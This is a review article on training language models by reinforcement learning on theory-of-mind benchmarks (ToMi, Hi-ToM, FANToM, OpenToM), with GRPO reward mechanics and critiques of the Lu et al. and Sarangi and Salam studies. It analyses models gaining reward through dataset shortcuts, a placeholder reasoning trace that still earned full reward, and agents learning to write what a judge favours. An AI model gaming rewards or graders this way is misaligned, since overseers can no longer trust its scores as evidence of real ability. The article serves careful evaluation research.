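# Reinforcement Learning for Social Reasoning and Social Interaction in Language Models

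## Background on mental-state questions, social goals and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning for social reasoning trains language models, by trial and reward, on tasks that depend on what other people believe, want or intend. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers hope to produce models that keep track of who knows what, negotiate sensibly and cooperate with people who have not said what they think or want. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) lists natural, safe and personalised interaction among the benefits, and acknowledges that the same skill could serve a persuasive or deceptive agent.

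The score can come from a program, from a judge or conversation partner, or from the rules of a game. For a question with a known answer, a short program compares the model's answer with the right one. This check is hard to exploit but ignores everything except the answer. A conversation has no answer key, so the score comes from the agent's conversation partner or from a judge, a second language model that reads the conversation and scores it. A judge can assess the whole conversation, but the agent can learn to write what the judge favors. In a hidden-role game such as Werewolf, where some players conceal which side they are on, the rules determine who won. That result is indisputable, but a single win or loss at the end of a long game gives little information about which remarks led to it.

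### False beliefs and the order of a question

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want, know or intend. Psychologists test it in children with the Sally-Anne story. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and while she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The experimenter then asks the child where Sally will look for it. A child who answers "in the basket" has separated Sally's belief from their own. Psychologists call this a false-belief test because Sally's belief is wrong. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (Le, Boureau and Nickel, 2019) explains that the experimenter also asks two control questions, where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, to catch children who are guessing or have lost track of the story.

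The test depends on Sally's belief being false. Had she stayed and watched, "where will she look?" would have the same answer as "where is it?", and a child could get it right without thinking about Sally. Le and colleagues found that neural networks of the time showed this problem. A Relation Network, for example, answered 96 percent of first-order questions correctly when the character's belief matched reality and 10 percent when it did not.

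Beliefs can also be about other beliefs. In a story that the psychologists Perner and Wimmer used in 1985, John and Mary meet an ice-cream seller in the park, who tells them he will be there all afternoon. Mary leaves. The seller then tells John that he is moving to the church, and on the way there he meets Mary and tells her too. If asked where John thinks Mary will go for ice cream, the correct answer is the park, because John doesn't know that the seller also told Mary. John is wrong about what Mary believes, although her own belief is true.

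The order of a mental-state question is the number of nested minds in it. "Where does Anne think it is?" is first-order, and "Where does Anne think Sally thinks it is?" is second-order. A question about where the object really is has order zero.

### The test sets

Computer scientists turned these stories into question-answering tests by generating them from templates. That gave them thousands of examples with known answers, but it also made the stories predictable. Le and colleagues wrote a handful of rules that ignored the characters and still solved two earlier test sets perfectly. For a first-order question, the rule was roughly to give the object's last location before somebody's last exit. They likened this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading human reactions. Their own test set, ToMi, shuffles the events, adds distractors and asks six questions about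 every story. A story counts as solved only if all six answers are right. The same rules solved 36.5 percent of ToMi's stories.

*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends the nesting to order four. Its stories have five characters, who move an object around and leave the room one by one, and half of the stories then add misleading messages. In one story, a pear starts in a red chest. Emma moves it to a blue suitcase and leaves, followed by Charlotte and Benjamin. Aiden moves it to a blue crate and leaves. Isabella, now alone, puts it back in the red chest and leaves. Aiden then tells everyone that the pear is in a blue drawer.

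Two rules determine the answers. A listener trusts a speaker who left the room later than the listener did, and a speaker always assumes that listeners trust what they hear. Charlotte left before Aiden, so she believes his claim that the pear is in the drawer. Isabella left last and knows that it is not there. But the correct answer to "where does Aiden think Isabella thinks the pear is?" is the drawer, because Aiden assumes that she believed him.

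Each Hi-ToM question has 15 options, so random guessing scores about 6.7 percent, according to *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026). When He and colleagues tested GPT-4 in June 2023, it answered just under 60 percent of the questions correctly. When an answer counted only if all the lower-order answers about the same story were also correct, performance fell from near perfect at order zero to near zero at order four.

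A question's labelled order can overstate how much mental-state tracking it requires. If Anne and Sally watched everything together, asking what Anne thinks Sally thinks is no harder than asking what Sally thinks. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) therefore measured effective order, which counts only the layers that rest on a distinct event in the story. Among each benchmark's highest-order questions, 36.2 percent in ToMi, 6.6 percent in ExploreToM and 2.5 percent in Hi-ToM needed every layer. Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions had a mean effective order of 2.07, so a high score on them is weaker evidence of deep nesting than their label suggests.

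The table lists the sets that researchers most often train or test on.

| Test set | Form | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Generated stories | Where an object is and was, and where characters will look for it, up to second order |
| Hi-ToM | Generated stories, half of them with misleading messages | Where an object is, and nested beliefs about it, orders 0 to 4 |
| FANToM | Conversations that characters join and leave | Who knows what, given what each of them missed |
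| ExploreToM | Adversarially generated stories, bare or rewritten as fuller prose | Beliefs, many of them false |
| OpenToM | Longer stories written by a language model | Locations, the state of containers and a character's attitude, at first and second order |
| BigToM | Stories from controlled templates | A larger battery of mental-state questions |
| ToMATO | Conversations | Beliefs, knowledge, intentions, desires and emotions |
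| MMToM | Text and visual input about a character at home | That character's beliefs and goals |
| MuMA-ToM | Stories with visual input | Mental states, from text and vision together |

The division into stories, conversations and visual material comes from Zhong and colleagues. The descriptions of ExploreToM and OpenToM come from Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, and that of MMToM comes from *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026). Four of the eight sets that Zhong and colleagues audited allow shortcuts, which are rules that give the right answer without the reasoning the question is meant to test.

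All nine sets test the model as a reader. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) moved the questions into conversations because the usual evaluations used passive narratives without interaction, but even there the model only answers questions about people who never talk back to it. Training on social goals removes that limit. A social goal is what a character in a simulated conversation privately wants to achieve. For example, one character may hope to sell a bicycle for at least 200 dollars while the partner hopes to pay 150. In collections of role-played scenes such as SOTOPIA, the agent and its partner talk, and a judge then rates how well each of them did. Some researchers train a reward model to predict the judge's score and use its predictions as rewards during training. In principle, pursuing social goals draws on the same skill as answering mental-state questions, since a seller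 who can work out the buyer's limit should do better than one who can't. Whether training improves that skill is harder to establish than whether it raises the score.

### Supervised fine-tuning and verifiable rewards

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on questions paired with answers, raising the probability of each given answer. The model doesn't attempt its own answers during training, so it gets no correction for its own mistakes. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on belief questions using only the correct answers, such as "blue suitcase", without the reasoning that leads to them.

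Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on its own attempts at questions with stored answers. The model writes a reasoning trace (the text before the final answer) and then the answer. A simple program compares this answer with the stored one and, in the most basic version, returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training increases the average reward across all the questions. The method uses no human raters, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) considers its advance over reinforcement learning from human feedback. It also uses no human-written example reasoning, so the model has to find its own text that tends to end in correct answers.

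*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) attributes the method's success in mathematics and code to a reliable check that the model cannot directly manipulate. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that the reward also encourages a model to guess when it is uncertain, because it penalizes a wrong answer no more than an admission of ignorance. This side effect matters for multiple-choice questions about beliefs.

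The idea of using reinforcement learning for social reasoning came from work on mathematics. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) took a 7-billion-parameter model that had already had supervised fine-tuning and trained it by reinforcement on about 144,000 maths questions. Its accuracy rose from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on the harder MATH set. It also improved on tests outside the training material, such as the Chinese-language CMATH, where accuracy rose from 84.6 to 88.8 percent. The rewards came from a reward model trained on rule-checked answers. DeepSeek-R1 (2025) used rule-based rewards for giving the right answer and keeping to a set format, and both its accuracy and the length of its responses grew during training. Logic-RL then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on synthetic logic puzzles, and the model also improved at competition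 mathematics.

Sarangi and Salam say these results directly motivated their work. If rewarding right answers to logic puzzles produces reasoning that transfers to mathematics, then rewarding right answers to Sally-Anne stories might produce a theory of mind that transfers to other social questions. Belief questions generated from templates also suit the method, because the program that writes the story can work out the answer. The alternative was a prompting scheme such as SimToM, which has the model take a character's perspective before it answers. Such schemes add steps to every question, and Sarangi and Salam report that they do little for small models.

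Lu and colleagues point out that the earlier successes of reinforcement learning came in formal domains with well-defined rules, such as mathematics, whereas social questions depend on unstated common sense. *DeepSeekMath* also gives a reason to lower expectations. The researchers sampled many answers to each question before and after reinforcement learning. Afterwards the majority answer was right more often, but the chance that at least one answer was right did not improve. Training seemed to make the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, without adding any basic ability. The team suspected that its narrow choice of training questions was partly responsible, so the finding may not be general. Zhong and colleagues are more optimistic about the same idea, and expect rewarded reasoning to draw out a theory of mind that the model acquired in pretraining. On either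 reading, much depends on the abilities the model had before reinforcement learning.

### How GRPO turns scores into updates

A score means little on its own. A reward of 1 is unremarkable on a question that the model always gets right and valuable on one that it nearly always gets wrong. Training algorithms therefore compute an advantage, which is how much better an attempt did than expected. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, finds out what to expect by sampling a group of answers to the same question. For answer $i$ in a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage is

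$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

An answer's advantage is the difference between its reward and the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Lu and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question. If 4 of the 16 are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the general rule that, with right-or-wrong rewards, a right answer's advantage is the square root of the ratio of wrong answers to right ones.

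GRPO therefore reinforces rare successes most strongly, which is useful when they come from good reasoning but a problem when they come from luck. On a Hi-ToM question with 15 options, a model that picked at random would choose the right one at least once in 16 tries about two times in three. The checking program would give that lucky guess the same reward as a reasoned answer. The basic form of GRPO also gives every token (the word or word fragment that a model writes at each step) in a response the same advantage, so when muddled reasoning ends in the right option, training reinforces the muddled reasoning too.

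Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, estimates the expected reward with a second trained model, usually about the same size as the first. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same question. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also does without the second model, but measures each reward against the whole training batch. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced to stop a single update from changing the model too much.

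The choice of method affects how to interpret the experiments on belief questions, since Lu and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues used GRPO, while Sarangi and Salam used REINFORCE++. Hu and colleagues, who developed REINFORCE++, argue that GRPO encourages overfitting to particular questions because it rewards an answer for scoring better than other answers to the same question. When they trained on only 30 competition problems, GRPO reached 95 percent on those problems and 0 percent on the following year's competition, while REINFORCE++ reached 71 and 2.5 percent. The test was extreme, and both methods did poorly on the new problems, but the training sets for belief questions are small too. Lu and colleagues used 3,200 questions, compared with 144,000 in *DeepSeekMath*.

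Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of answers that all score the same, because every reward equals the group average and every advantage is zero. This happens whether the answers are all right or all wrong. The model therefore learns only from questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and a weak model may get no signal from the hardest ones. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) lists larger groups and selective sampling as partial remedies, and proposes giving every right answer +1 and every wrong answer −1 regardless of the rest of the group. The basic version of REINFORCE++ avoids this problem because a group of all wrong answers still scores below the rest of the batch.

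Nearly equal scores cause a different problem. Suppose a judge gives one conversation 0.70 and another 0.71. In a group of two, GRPO turns these scores into advantages of −1 and +1, the same as it would for scores of 0 and 1. Hu and colleagues warn that the advantage "explodes" when rewards are this close. That is an overstatement, since the advantage can't exceed 3.87 in a group of 16, but the concern is fair. A judge that rates conversations on a scale can produce such small differences, unlike a program that returns only right or wrong, and GRPO will then train on the judge's noise as strongly as on a real difference between two conversations.

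## Training small models on belief questions with checkable answers

In the spring of 2025, Lu and colleagues applied GRPO to belief questions. They trained five models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family. Four have 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the fifth, 7B-1M, also has 7 billion but accepts texts of up to a million tokens. Accuracy rose steeply at every size. It is less clear what the models learned, and the team changed its answer between the paper's first version in April and its revision in May.

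### The questions and the reward

The team generated 3,000 questions with Hi-ToM's own script, 600 for each order from zero to four. They kept all the fourth-order questions out of training, to test the models on deeper nesting than they had practised. They used 2,000 of the remaining questions for training and 400 for validation. To the training set they added 1,200 questions from ExploreToM, leaving out yes-or-no questions because their heavily skewed answers had kept models from learning to reason correctly in preliminary runs. The final training set had 3,200 questions about 900 stories.

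Hi-ToM normally gives models four assumptions about its characters' behavior. The training prompt kept two: characters see everything that happens before they leave a room, and one character can infer another's state of mind only if the two have shared a room or communicated. The team dropped the assumptions about lying, trusting whoever left later, and private messages. Those assumptions determine the answer in many of the stories with misleading messages, so the models had to learn them from the rewards. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning Hi-ToM's conventions rather than learning to track beliefs. This effect may be limited, though, because the untrained models did no better when the team gave them the full list.

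A response received +1 if it put its reasoning and answer inside the required markers and −1 if it did not. It received a further +2 if the format was correct and the answer matched the stored one, and −2 otherwise. The total reward was therefore +3 for a right answer in the right format, −1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −3 for any response that broke the format.

Take again a group of 16 responses with 4 right answers, and suppose that all 16 keep to the format. The rewards are four of +3 and twelve of −1, which gives

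$$\text{mean} = \frac{4 \cdot 3 + 12 \cdot (-1)}{16} = 0, \qquad \text{std} = \sqrt{\frac{4 \cdot 3^2 + 12 \cdot (-1)^2}{16}} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$$

The advantages are 1.73 and −0.58, the same as with a reward of 1 or 0, because the advantage formula cancels the scale of the rewards. The specific reward values affect the advantages only when a group contains all three outcomes. If one of the twelve wrong responses also breaks the format, its advantage is about −1.54, against −0.47 for the other wrong responses and 1.67 for the right ones. The format reward therefore mainly affects training early on, while the model still makes formatting mistakes.

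Neither part of the reward depends on what the model writes between the markers, so three irrelevant words there earn the same +1 as a careful account of who saw what.

Training went through the 3,200 questions twice, in 800 updates of 8 questions each, and sampled about 102,000 responses. For comparison, the team also fine-tuned each model on the same questions with supervised learning.

### Accuracy after reinforcement learning and after supervised fine-tuning

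The table shows the percentage of correct answers Lu and colleagues measured on the unseen fourth-order questions and on ToMi, which they did not use in training. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning and "SFT" for supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | Fourth order, untrained | After RL | After SFT | ToMi, untrained | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 29.4 | 54.3 | 77.8 |
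| 1.5B | 25.2 | 89.3 | 86.2 | 54.1 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| 3B | 27.5 | 88.2 | 92.7 | 47.8 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| 7B | 28.8 | 82.8 | 94.0 | 54.7 | 74.0 | 80.9 |
| 7B-1M | 17.8 | 94.5 | 93.7 | 54.9 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4o | 46.2 | | | 62.0 | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.7 | | | 57.2 | | |

Taken at face value, the fourth-order results are remarkable. Models trained on questions with at most three levels of nested belief also handled questions with four, and all of them beat the far larger GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

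The results by model size give reason to doubt that the fourth-order questions require a model to track four points of view at once. After reinforcement learning, the 0.5B model scored three points higher on these questions than the standard 7B model, which has 14 times as many parameters. That gap may well be noise, because results can vary widely between runs. When the team fine-tuned the 7B-1M model on 800, 1,600 and 3,200 examples, its fourth-order accuracy went from 86 to 65 and then to 94 percent. Even so, extra parameters should help a model track that many points of view, and apart from the 7B-1M result there is little sign that they did.

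After reinforcement learning, four of the five models scored higher on the harder fourth-order questions alone than on the original Hi-ToM set, which mixes all five orders. The 0.5B model scored 70.8 percent on the mixed set, 15 points below its fourth-order score. The fifth model, the standard 7B, scored about the same on both. In He and colleagues' tests, by contrast, GPT-4's accuracy fell as the order rose. The mixed and fourth-order sets contain different stories, so the comparison is loose, but a model that works through the nesting one layer at a time would be expected to do worse on the fourth-order questions.

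A model can answer some fourth-order belief questions without reasoning about nested beliefs. In a one-room story with five characters, no messages and one departure at a time, the answer to "where does A think B thinks C thinks D thinks the object is?" is always where the object was when the first of those four left. Until then all four had seen the same events, and the others knew that the character who left learned nothing new afterwards. The question names four of the five characters, so if the omitted one is random, a model that always gave the object's location at the first departure would be right at least four times in five. Hi-ToM's longer stories and messages complicate this, and the small models may have learned something else, but a 0.5B model could easily learn a rule of this kind.

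Supervised fine-tuning, which taught the models to output answers with no reasoning, beat reinforcement learning in 18 of 25 comparisons across the five models and five test sets. Most of the margins were small. The largest was on ToMi, where the 0.5B model scored 77.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 54.3 percent after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on just 800 examples was enough to bring the 0.5B model to 80 percent on fourth-order questions. Lu and colleagues concluded that models may be able to solve these tests without explicitly simulating mental states, which is the ability the tests were designed to probe.

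The trained models did much worse when the stories were reworded. They had trained only on ExploreToM's bare stories, not on the "infilled" versions, which read like fiction. After reinforcement learning they scored 90 to 93 percent on bare stories and 15 to 21 points less on infilled ones, while GPT-4o lost about 5 points and DeepSeek-V3 less than one. The trained models still scored higher than GPT-4o on the infilled stories, with 71 to 78 percent against 62, so they had learned more than sentence patterns. But part of their gain depended on how the training stories were worded.

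Every model scored slightly lower on GSM8K after reinforcement learning on belief questions, with losses ranging from 0.3 points for the 7B-1M model to 2.8 for the 1.5B model. Lu and colleagues interpret this as showing that the training did no harm, which is fair for the larger models but a little generous for the two smallest. None of the models showed the improvement in mathematics that Logic-RL had reported.

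### Reasoning collapse

In mathematics, researchers had seen responses get longer as reinforcement learning raised accuracy. Lu and colleagues saw responses get shorter in their three smaller models, which they called "reasoning collapse". The 1.5B model's responses on Hi-ToM became 88.4 percent shorter while its accuracy rose from 40.7 to 79.2 percent. The 3B model's responses kept shrinking as its reward kept rising. The 7B models' responses stayed about the same length.

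One of their examples shows what was left. Five characters are in a room with a tomato in a red envelope. Ella leaves. Mila moves the tomato to a blue bathtub and leaves, then Benjamin leaves. Gracie moves it to a red bucket and leaves, then William puts it back in the red envelope and leaves. Benjamin then privately tells Ella that the tomato is in the blue bathtub. The question is where Gracie thinks William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks the tomato is. Gracie and William don't know about the private message, so the answer is the red envelope, where the tomato was when Ella left.

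- The 7B-1M model went through the moves in order, noted that a private message does not change what the others believe, and answered correctly. It also mentioned Mila leaving "before telling Ella", although Mila tells nobody anything in the story.
- The 3B model answered correctly too, but claimed that the tomato was still in the red envelope when Benjamin last saw it. Benjamin had watched Mila move it.
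- The 1.5B model wrote a single sentence, which left out two of the four characters, and gave the wrong answer.
- The 0.5B model copied the placeholder text "reasoning process here" from its instructions and then gave the right answer.

The last response would have earned the full reward of +3, but it isn't strong evidence that the model tracked the characters' beliefs. The tomato really is in the red envelope at the end, so a model that ignored all four characters and reported the tomato's location would also have answered correctly.

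GRPO may be part of the reason the traces shrank. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out that the algorithm divides each response's contribution by its length. If two right answers have the same advantage and one has 20 tokens and the other 200, each token of the short one gets ten times the weight. This favours short right answers and long wrong ones, because a long wrong answer spreads its penalty over more tokens. A model that is mostly right should therefore drift towards shorter responses. However, *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that in ordinary GRPO these two biases roughly balance within each step, so they have little effect on training. Lu and colleagues did not test either claim. Their 7B models also reached high accuracy under the same algorithm but kept their long responses, so division by length can't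 be the full explanation.

A simpler explanation is that long reasoning made the small models less accurate. Each extra sentence gives a weak model another chance to misstate who left when, as the 3B model did with Benjamin. If its short responses are right more often than its long ones, GRPO will make short responses more common, and nothing in the reward counteracts this. This is a conjecture, but it fits the results of supervised fine-tuning, where the models did well without a reasoning trace. It also fits a change in the 7B model, which sometimes rechecked its account of the story midway through training but no longer did so by the end. The team suspected that the questions could be answered without such checks.

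### Did the 7B model's traces contain real reasoning?

Lu and colleagues credited the 7B models with tracking beliefs explicitly. They had two pieces of evidence besides reading the traces.

For the first, they asked GPT-4.1 to rate traces on the 600 fourth-order questions from 0 to 10 for both logical coherence and agreement with the facts of the story. They averaged the two ratings and rescaled the result to a 0-to-1 scale. Reinforcement learning raised the 7B-1M model's score from 0.52 to 0.72, close to GPT-4o's 0.73, and the 3B model's score from 0.42 to 0.60. These were the only two trained models they rated.

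The prompt gave GPT-4.1 the correct answer along with the trace, so it may have rated a trace higher just for reaching that answer. The 3B model's fourth-order accuracy rose from 27.5 to 88.2 percent over the same period, which may explain some of its improved rating. The coherence prompt also left out the story. The ratings are hard to reconcile with the idea of collapse, since they rose for a model whose traces were getting shorter. Accuracy and rated reasoning quality also diverged sharply. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest reasoning rating, 0.83, but answered 58.7 percent of the questions correctly, about 30 points fewer than the 3B model, which was rated 0.60.

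The team also gave GPT-4o-mini the traces that the 3B and 7B-1M models produced before and after training, and had it answer the same fourth-order questions. On its own, GPT-4o-mini got 30.5 percent right. With the trained 7B-1M model's traces, it beat DeepSeek-V3's 58.7 percent. To test whether GPT-4o-mini was just copying the answer from the end of the trace, the team removed the final sentence and repeated the test. GPT-4o-mini still beat DeepSeek-V3.

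This shows that the traces contained information that a different model could use, which the 0.5B model's placeholder text could not have provided. However, removing the last sentence is a weak control. In the tomato example, the 7B-1M model gives the red envelope as Ella's belief several times before its conclusion, so a reader could pick out the answer by noticing which container keeps coming up. The test also does not establish that the 7B-1M model used its own trace to reach its answer. Testing that would require changing the trace, for instance by having Ella leave later, and checking whether the model's answer changed with it.

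The examples also include a failure on a much easier question. In a ToMi story, a pumpkin is in a basket, Ava leaves the dining room, and Emily then moves the pumpkin to a bottle. Asked where Emily thinks Ava will look, the 7B-1M model answered the bottle, having reversed the order of events and written that Ava went into the study after the pumpkin was moved. The 3B model correctly answered the basket, but its explanation was that the story mentioned no other location. One story is weak evidence, but explicit belief tracking ought to be most reliable on this kind of question.

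### The change in conclusion

In the April version, Lu and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had effectively improved theory of mind in small models, and that the results challenged the assumption that only massive models like GPT-4 are good at it. They described the method as an efficient way to train social cognition. They said the collapse in the smaller models might point to shortcuts in the datasets, but treated this mainly as a caution for people building new datasets. Their conclusion dealt only with reinforcement learning.

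The May revision instead examines whether the tests require human-like reasoning at all, and supervised fine-tuning is central to its answer. The accuracy figures for reinforcement learning still stand. The team withdrew its claim that high accuracy showed theory of mind, except for the 7B models, where it still argued that training had produced belief tracking that another model could use.

Later work supports the more cautious reading. Zhong and colleagues found that exploiting accidental regularities can yield up to 99 percent accuracy on some theory-of-mind tasks, and that belief questions are among the most vulnerable to this. Sarangi and Salam trained small models in a similar way and found that the gains did not carry over to other datasets.

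## Whether trained models carry the skill to new tests

Lu and colleagues mostly tested their models on stories similar to those used in training. In July 2025, Sarangi and Salam published a broader test. They trained seven models, one on each combination of three datasets, and tested them on questions that differed from the training material in story style, depth of nesting or answer format. Accuracy rose steeply on the datasets each model was trained on, even when the nesting was deeper than in training, but it barely changed when the story style or answer format was new.

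### Seven models from three datasets

Sarangi and Salam started every run from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained with REINFORCE++, sampling eight responses per question and going through the training set ten times. A response earned 0.1 for putting its reasoning and answer inside the required markers, plus 1 if the answer was right. A right answer in the wrong format earned nothing. For each run, they kept the checkpoint that did best on validation questions.

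Each dataset supplied 900 questions for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing. The Hi-ToM training questions went up to third order, and a tenth of them were factual. Sarangi and Salam took two-option questions about false beliefs from FANToM and added true-belief and factual ones, because otherwise a model could score well by assuming every character is mistaken. According to *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (2024), the program that generates ExploreToM's stories searches a custom story language for complex plots. Sarangi and Salam used only the versions in fuller prose, whereas Lu and colleagues had trained on the bare versions.

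They kept three tests out of training: Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions, FANToM questions that ask for a list of characters, and all of OpenToM. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The first row is the untrained model, prompted to reason step by step for a fair comparison, since the trained models also reason before answering.

| Trained on | ExploreToM | FANToM, two options | Hi-ToM, orders 1 to 4 | OpenToM | FANToM lists |
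|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.5 | 27.0 | 44.4 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| Hi-ToM | 56.9 | 18.5 | 82.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| FANToM | 54.4 | 91.5 | 41.7 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 85.1 | 14.5 | 37.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| Hi-ToM and FANToM | 59.5 | 93.0 | 71.7 | 61.8 | 44.0 |
| Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | 83.2 | 24.0 | 81.2 | 61.2 | 45.9 |
| FANToM and ExploreToM | 79.0 | 91.0 | 42.5 | 56.9 | 43.6 |
| All three | 81.1 | 92.0 | 81.2 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

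The models gained about 65 points on FANToM, 27 to 39 on Hi-ToM and 22 to 28 on ExploreToM, all datasets used in training. They were scored on new questions of the same kind, so they had not simply memorised the training questions.

On OpenToM, the seven trained models scored between 56.9 and 61.8 percent, against 59.2 for the untrained model. The test had 600 questions, so sampling error alone is about two points. None of the seven clearly differs from the untrained model. Training on all three datasets together did not help either.

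Hi-ToM and OpenToM include nearly identical questions about where one character thinks another character thinks an object is. Training on Hi-ToM raised a model's accuracy on that benchmark's second-order questions from 48.3 to 77.5 percent, but its accuracy on OpenToM's second-order location questions went from 44 to 42 percent. Even half of the Hi-ToM gain would have been noticeable on OpenToM.

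A 7B model can learn to do well on OpenToM. Zhong and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model on OpenToM itself with reinforcement learning, and its accuracy rose from 46 to 89 percent. The skill also transfers somewhat, since Lu and colleagues' standard 7B model gained 19 points on ToMi without training on it. However, ToMi's template stories closely resemble Hi-ToM's, unlike OpenToM's longer narratives.

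Trained models usually did slightly worse than the untrained model on datasets they had not been trained on. The largest drop was on FANToM, from 27 to 14.5 percent after training on ExploreToM alone. Both figures are well below the 50 percent expected from random guessing between two options. The untrained model must have consistently favoured the wrong answer, presumably because it treated characters as knowing everything said in the conversation, including what they had missed. ExploreToM training apparently strengthened that tendency. The jump to 91 percent is therefore less impressive than it looks, because reversing every answer of the untrained model would already have scored about 73 percent.

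### When harder questions become easier

Sarangi and Salam trained six more models on Hi-ToM alone to see how the skill depends on nesting. Each model trained on 900 questions, divided equally among the chosen orders. The table also includes their original model, which was trained on orders 1 to 3.

| Trained on | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
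| Order 1 | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| Order 2 | 41.7 | 67.5 | 76.7 | 70.8 |
| Order 3 | 43.3 | 59.2 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| Order 4 | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| Orders 1 and 2 | 75.8 | 75.8 | 68.9 | 62.5 |
| Orders 1 to 3 | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |
| Orders 1 to 4 | 63.3 | 71.7 | 85.8 | 94.2 |

The untrained model does worse as the nesting deepens, apart from a small rise at the end. The model trained on orders 1 to 3 improves with each order and peaks on fourth-order questions, which were not in its training set. Adding them to the training set did not raise that peak. Sarangi and Salam argue that deeper nesting should be harder for a model with a real theory of mind. They conclude that the trained model had learned regularities in Hi-ToM's templates that predict the answer better as the order rises, though they did not identify these regularities.

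I think the result for the model trained only on fourth-order questions is stronger evidence than the inverted curve. That model's first-order accuracy fell from 65.8 to 35.0 percent. Anyone who can work out what Aiden thinks Isabella thinks Charlotte thinks Emma thinks should be able to work out what Emma thinks, so a model that can answer the first question but not the second has probably learned to do something other than work out what people think.

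One candidate is the rule already described for simple five-character stories, of always giving the object's location at the first departure. A question of order $k$ names $k$ of the five characters. If it picks them at random, the first character to leave is among them with probability $k/5$, and then the rule gives the right answer. Otherwise the rule is right only by coincidence, with some probability $c$, for instance because someone put the object back. Its expected accuracy is

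$$P(k) = \frac{k}{5} + \left(1 - \frac{k}{5}\right)c$$

With $c = 0.2$, the rule gives 36, 52, 68 and 84 percent for orders 1 to 4. The model trained only on order 4 scored 35.0, 52.5, 73.3 and 85.8 percent. The value of $c$ is a guess that happens to fit, and Hi-ToM's messages complicate the rule, so the match does not prove that the model used it. But under the rule, accuracy should rise with order for any $c$ below 1, whereas it should fall if the model tracks beliefs step by step.

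Not every row fits this pattern. The model trained on orders 1 and 2 improved by 40 points on third-order questions and 28 on fourth-order ones, though it still did worse on more deeply nested questions. (Sarangi and Salam put both gains at over 30 points, which doesn't match their own figure for the fourth order.) Of all the runs, this one looks most like a real skill extending to deeper nesting. Training on order 1 alone also helped a little with orders 2 and 3, although Sarangi and Salam describe it as failing to generalise upwards.

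Zhong and colleagues independently found the same inversion. After they trained on Hi-ToM, accuracy was higher on third- and fourth-order questions (above 95 percent) than on first- and second-order ones (89.5 percent).

### The same conversations, asked about differently

FANToM allows a cleaner test because the question can change while the story stays the same. Suppose four friends are chatting, one leaves to get coffee, and the others talk about a new dog. A model could be asked to choose between two options for what the absent friend believes about the dog, or to list everyone who knows its name. Both answers depend on who was present for that part of the conversation.

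The four models trained on FANToM scored at least 91 percent on the two-option questions. On the list questions they scored between 40.9 and 44.0 percent, compared with 43.0 for the untrained model. The best list score, 45.9, came from a model that had never trained on FANToM. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the models learned a rigid mapping from conversation and question type to answer. If the models had learned to represent what each character knows, they could have used that to answer both types of question.

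List questions are harder because the model has to judge every character, but this can't explain the gap. A model that judges each character correctly 91.5 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole list right about 70 percent of the time with four characters and 59 percent with six.

Another explanation is that training may have mostly fixed a problem with the two-option format, in which case there was little skill to transfer. The untrained model got only 27 percent of two-option questions right, which would imply that it misjudged three characters in four. But it also got 43 percent of the lists right, which would be nearly impossible at that error rate. It could evidently keep track of who knew what to some extent before training.

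Training changed how the models handled list questions but didn't make them better at these questions overall. Some list questions ask who could answer a question, and others ask who knows a piece of information. All four FANToM-trained models did worse than the untrained model on the first kind and better on the second. The model trained on all three datasets fell from 48.0 to 34.8 percent on the first kind and rose from 38.0 to 48.8 percent on the second.

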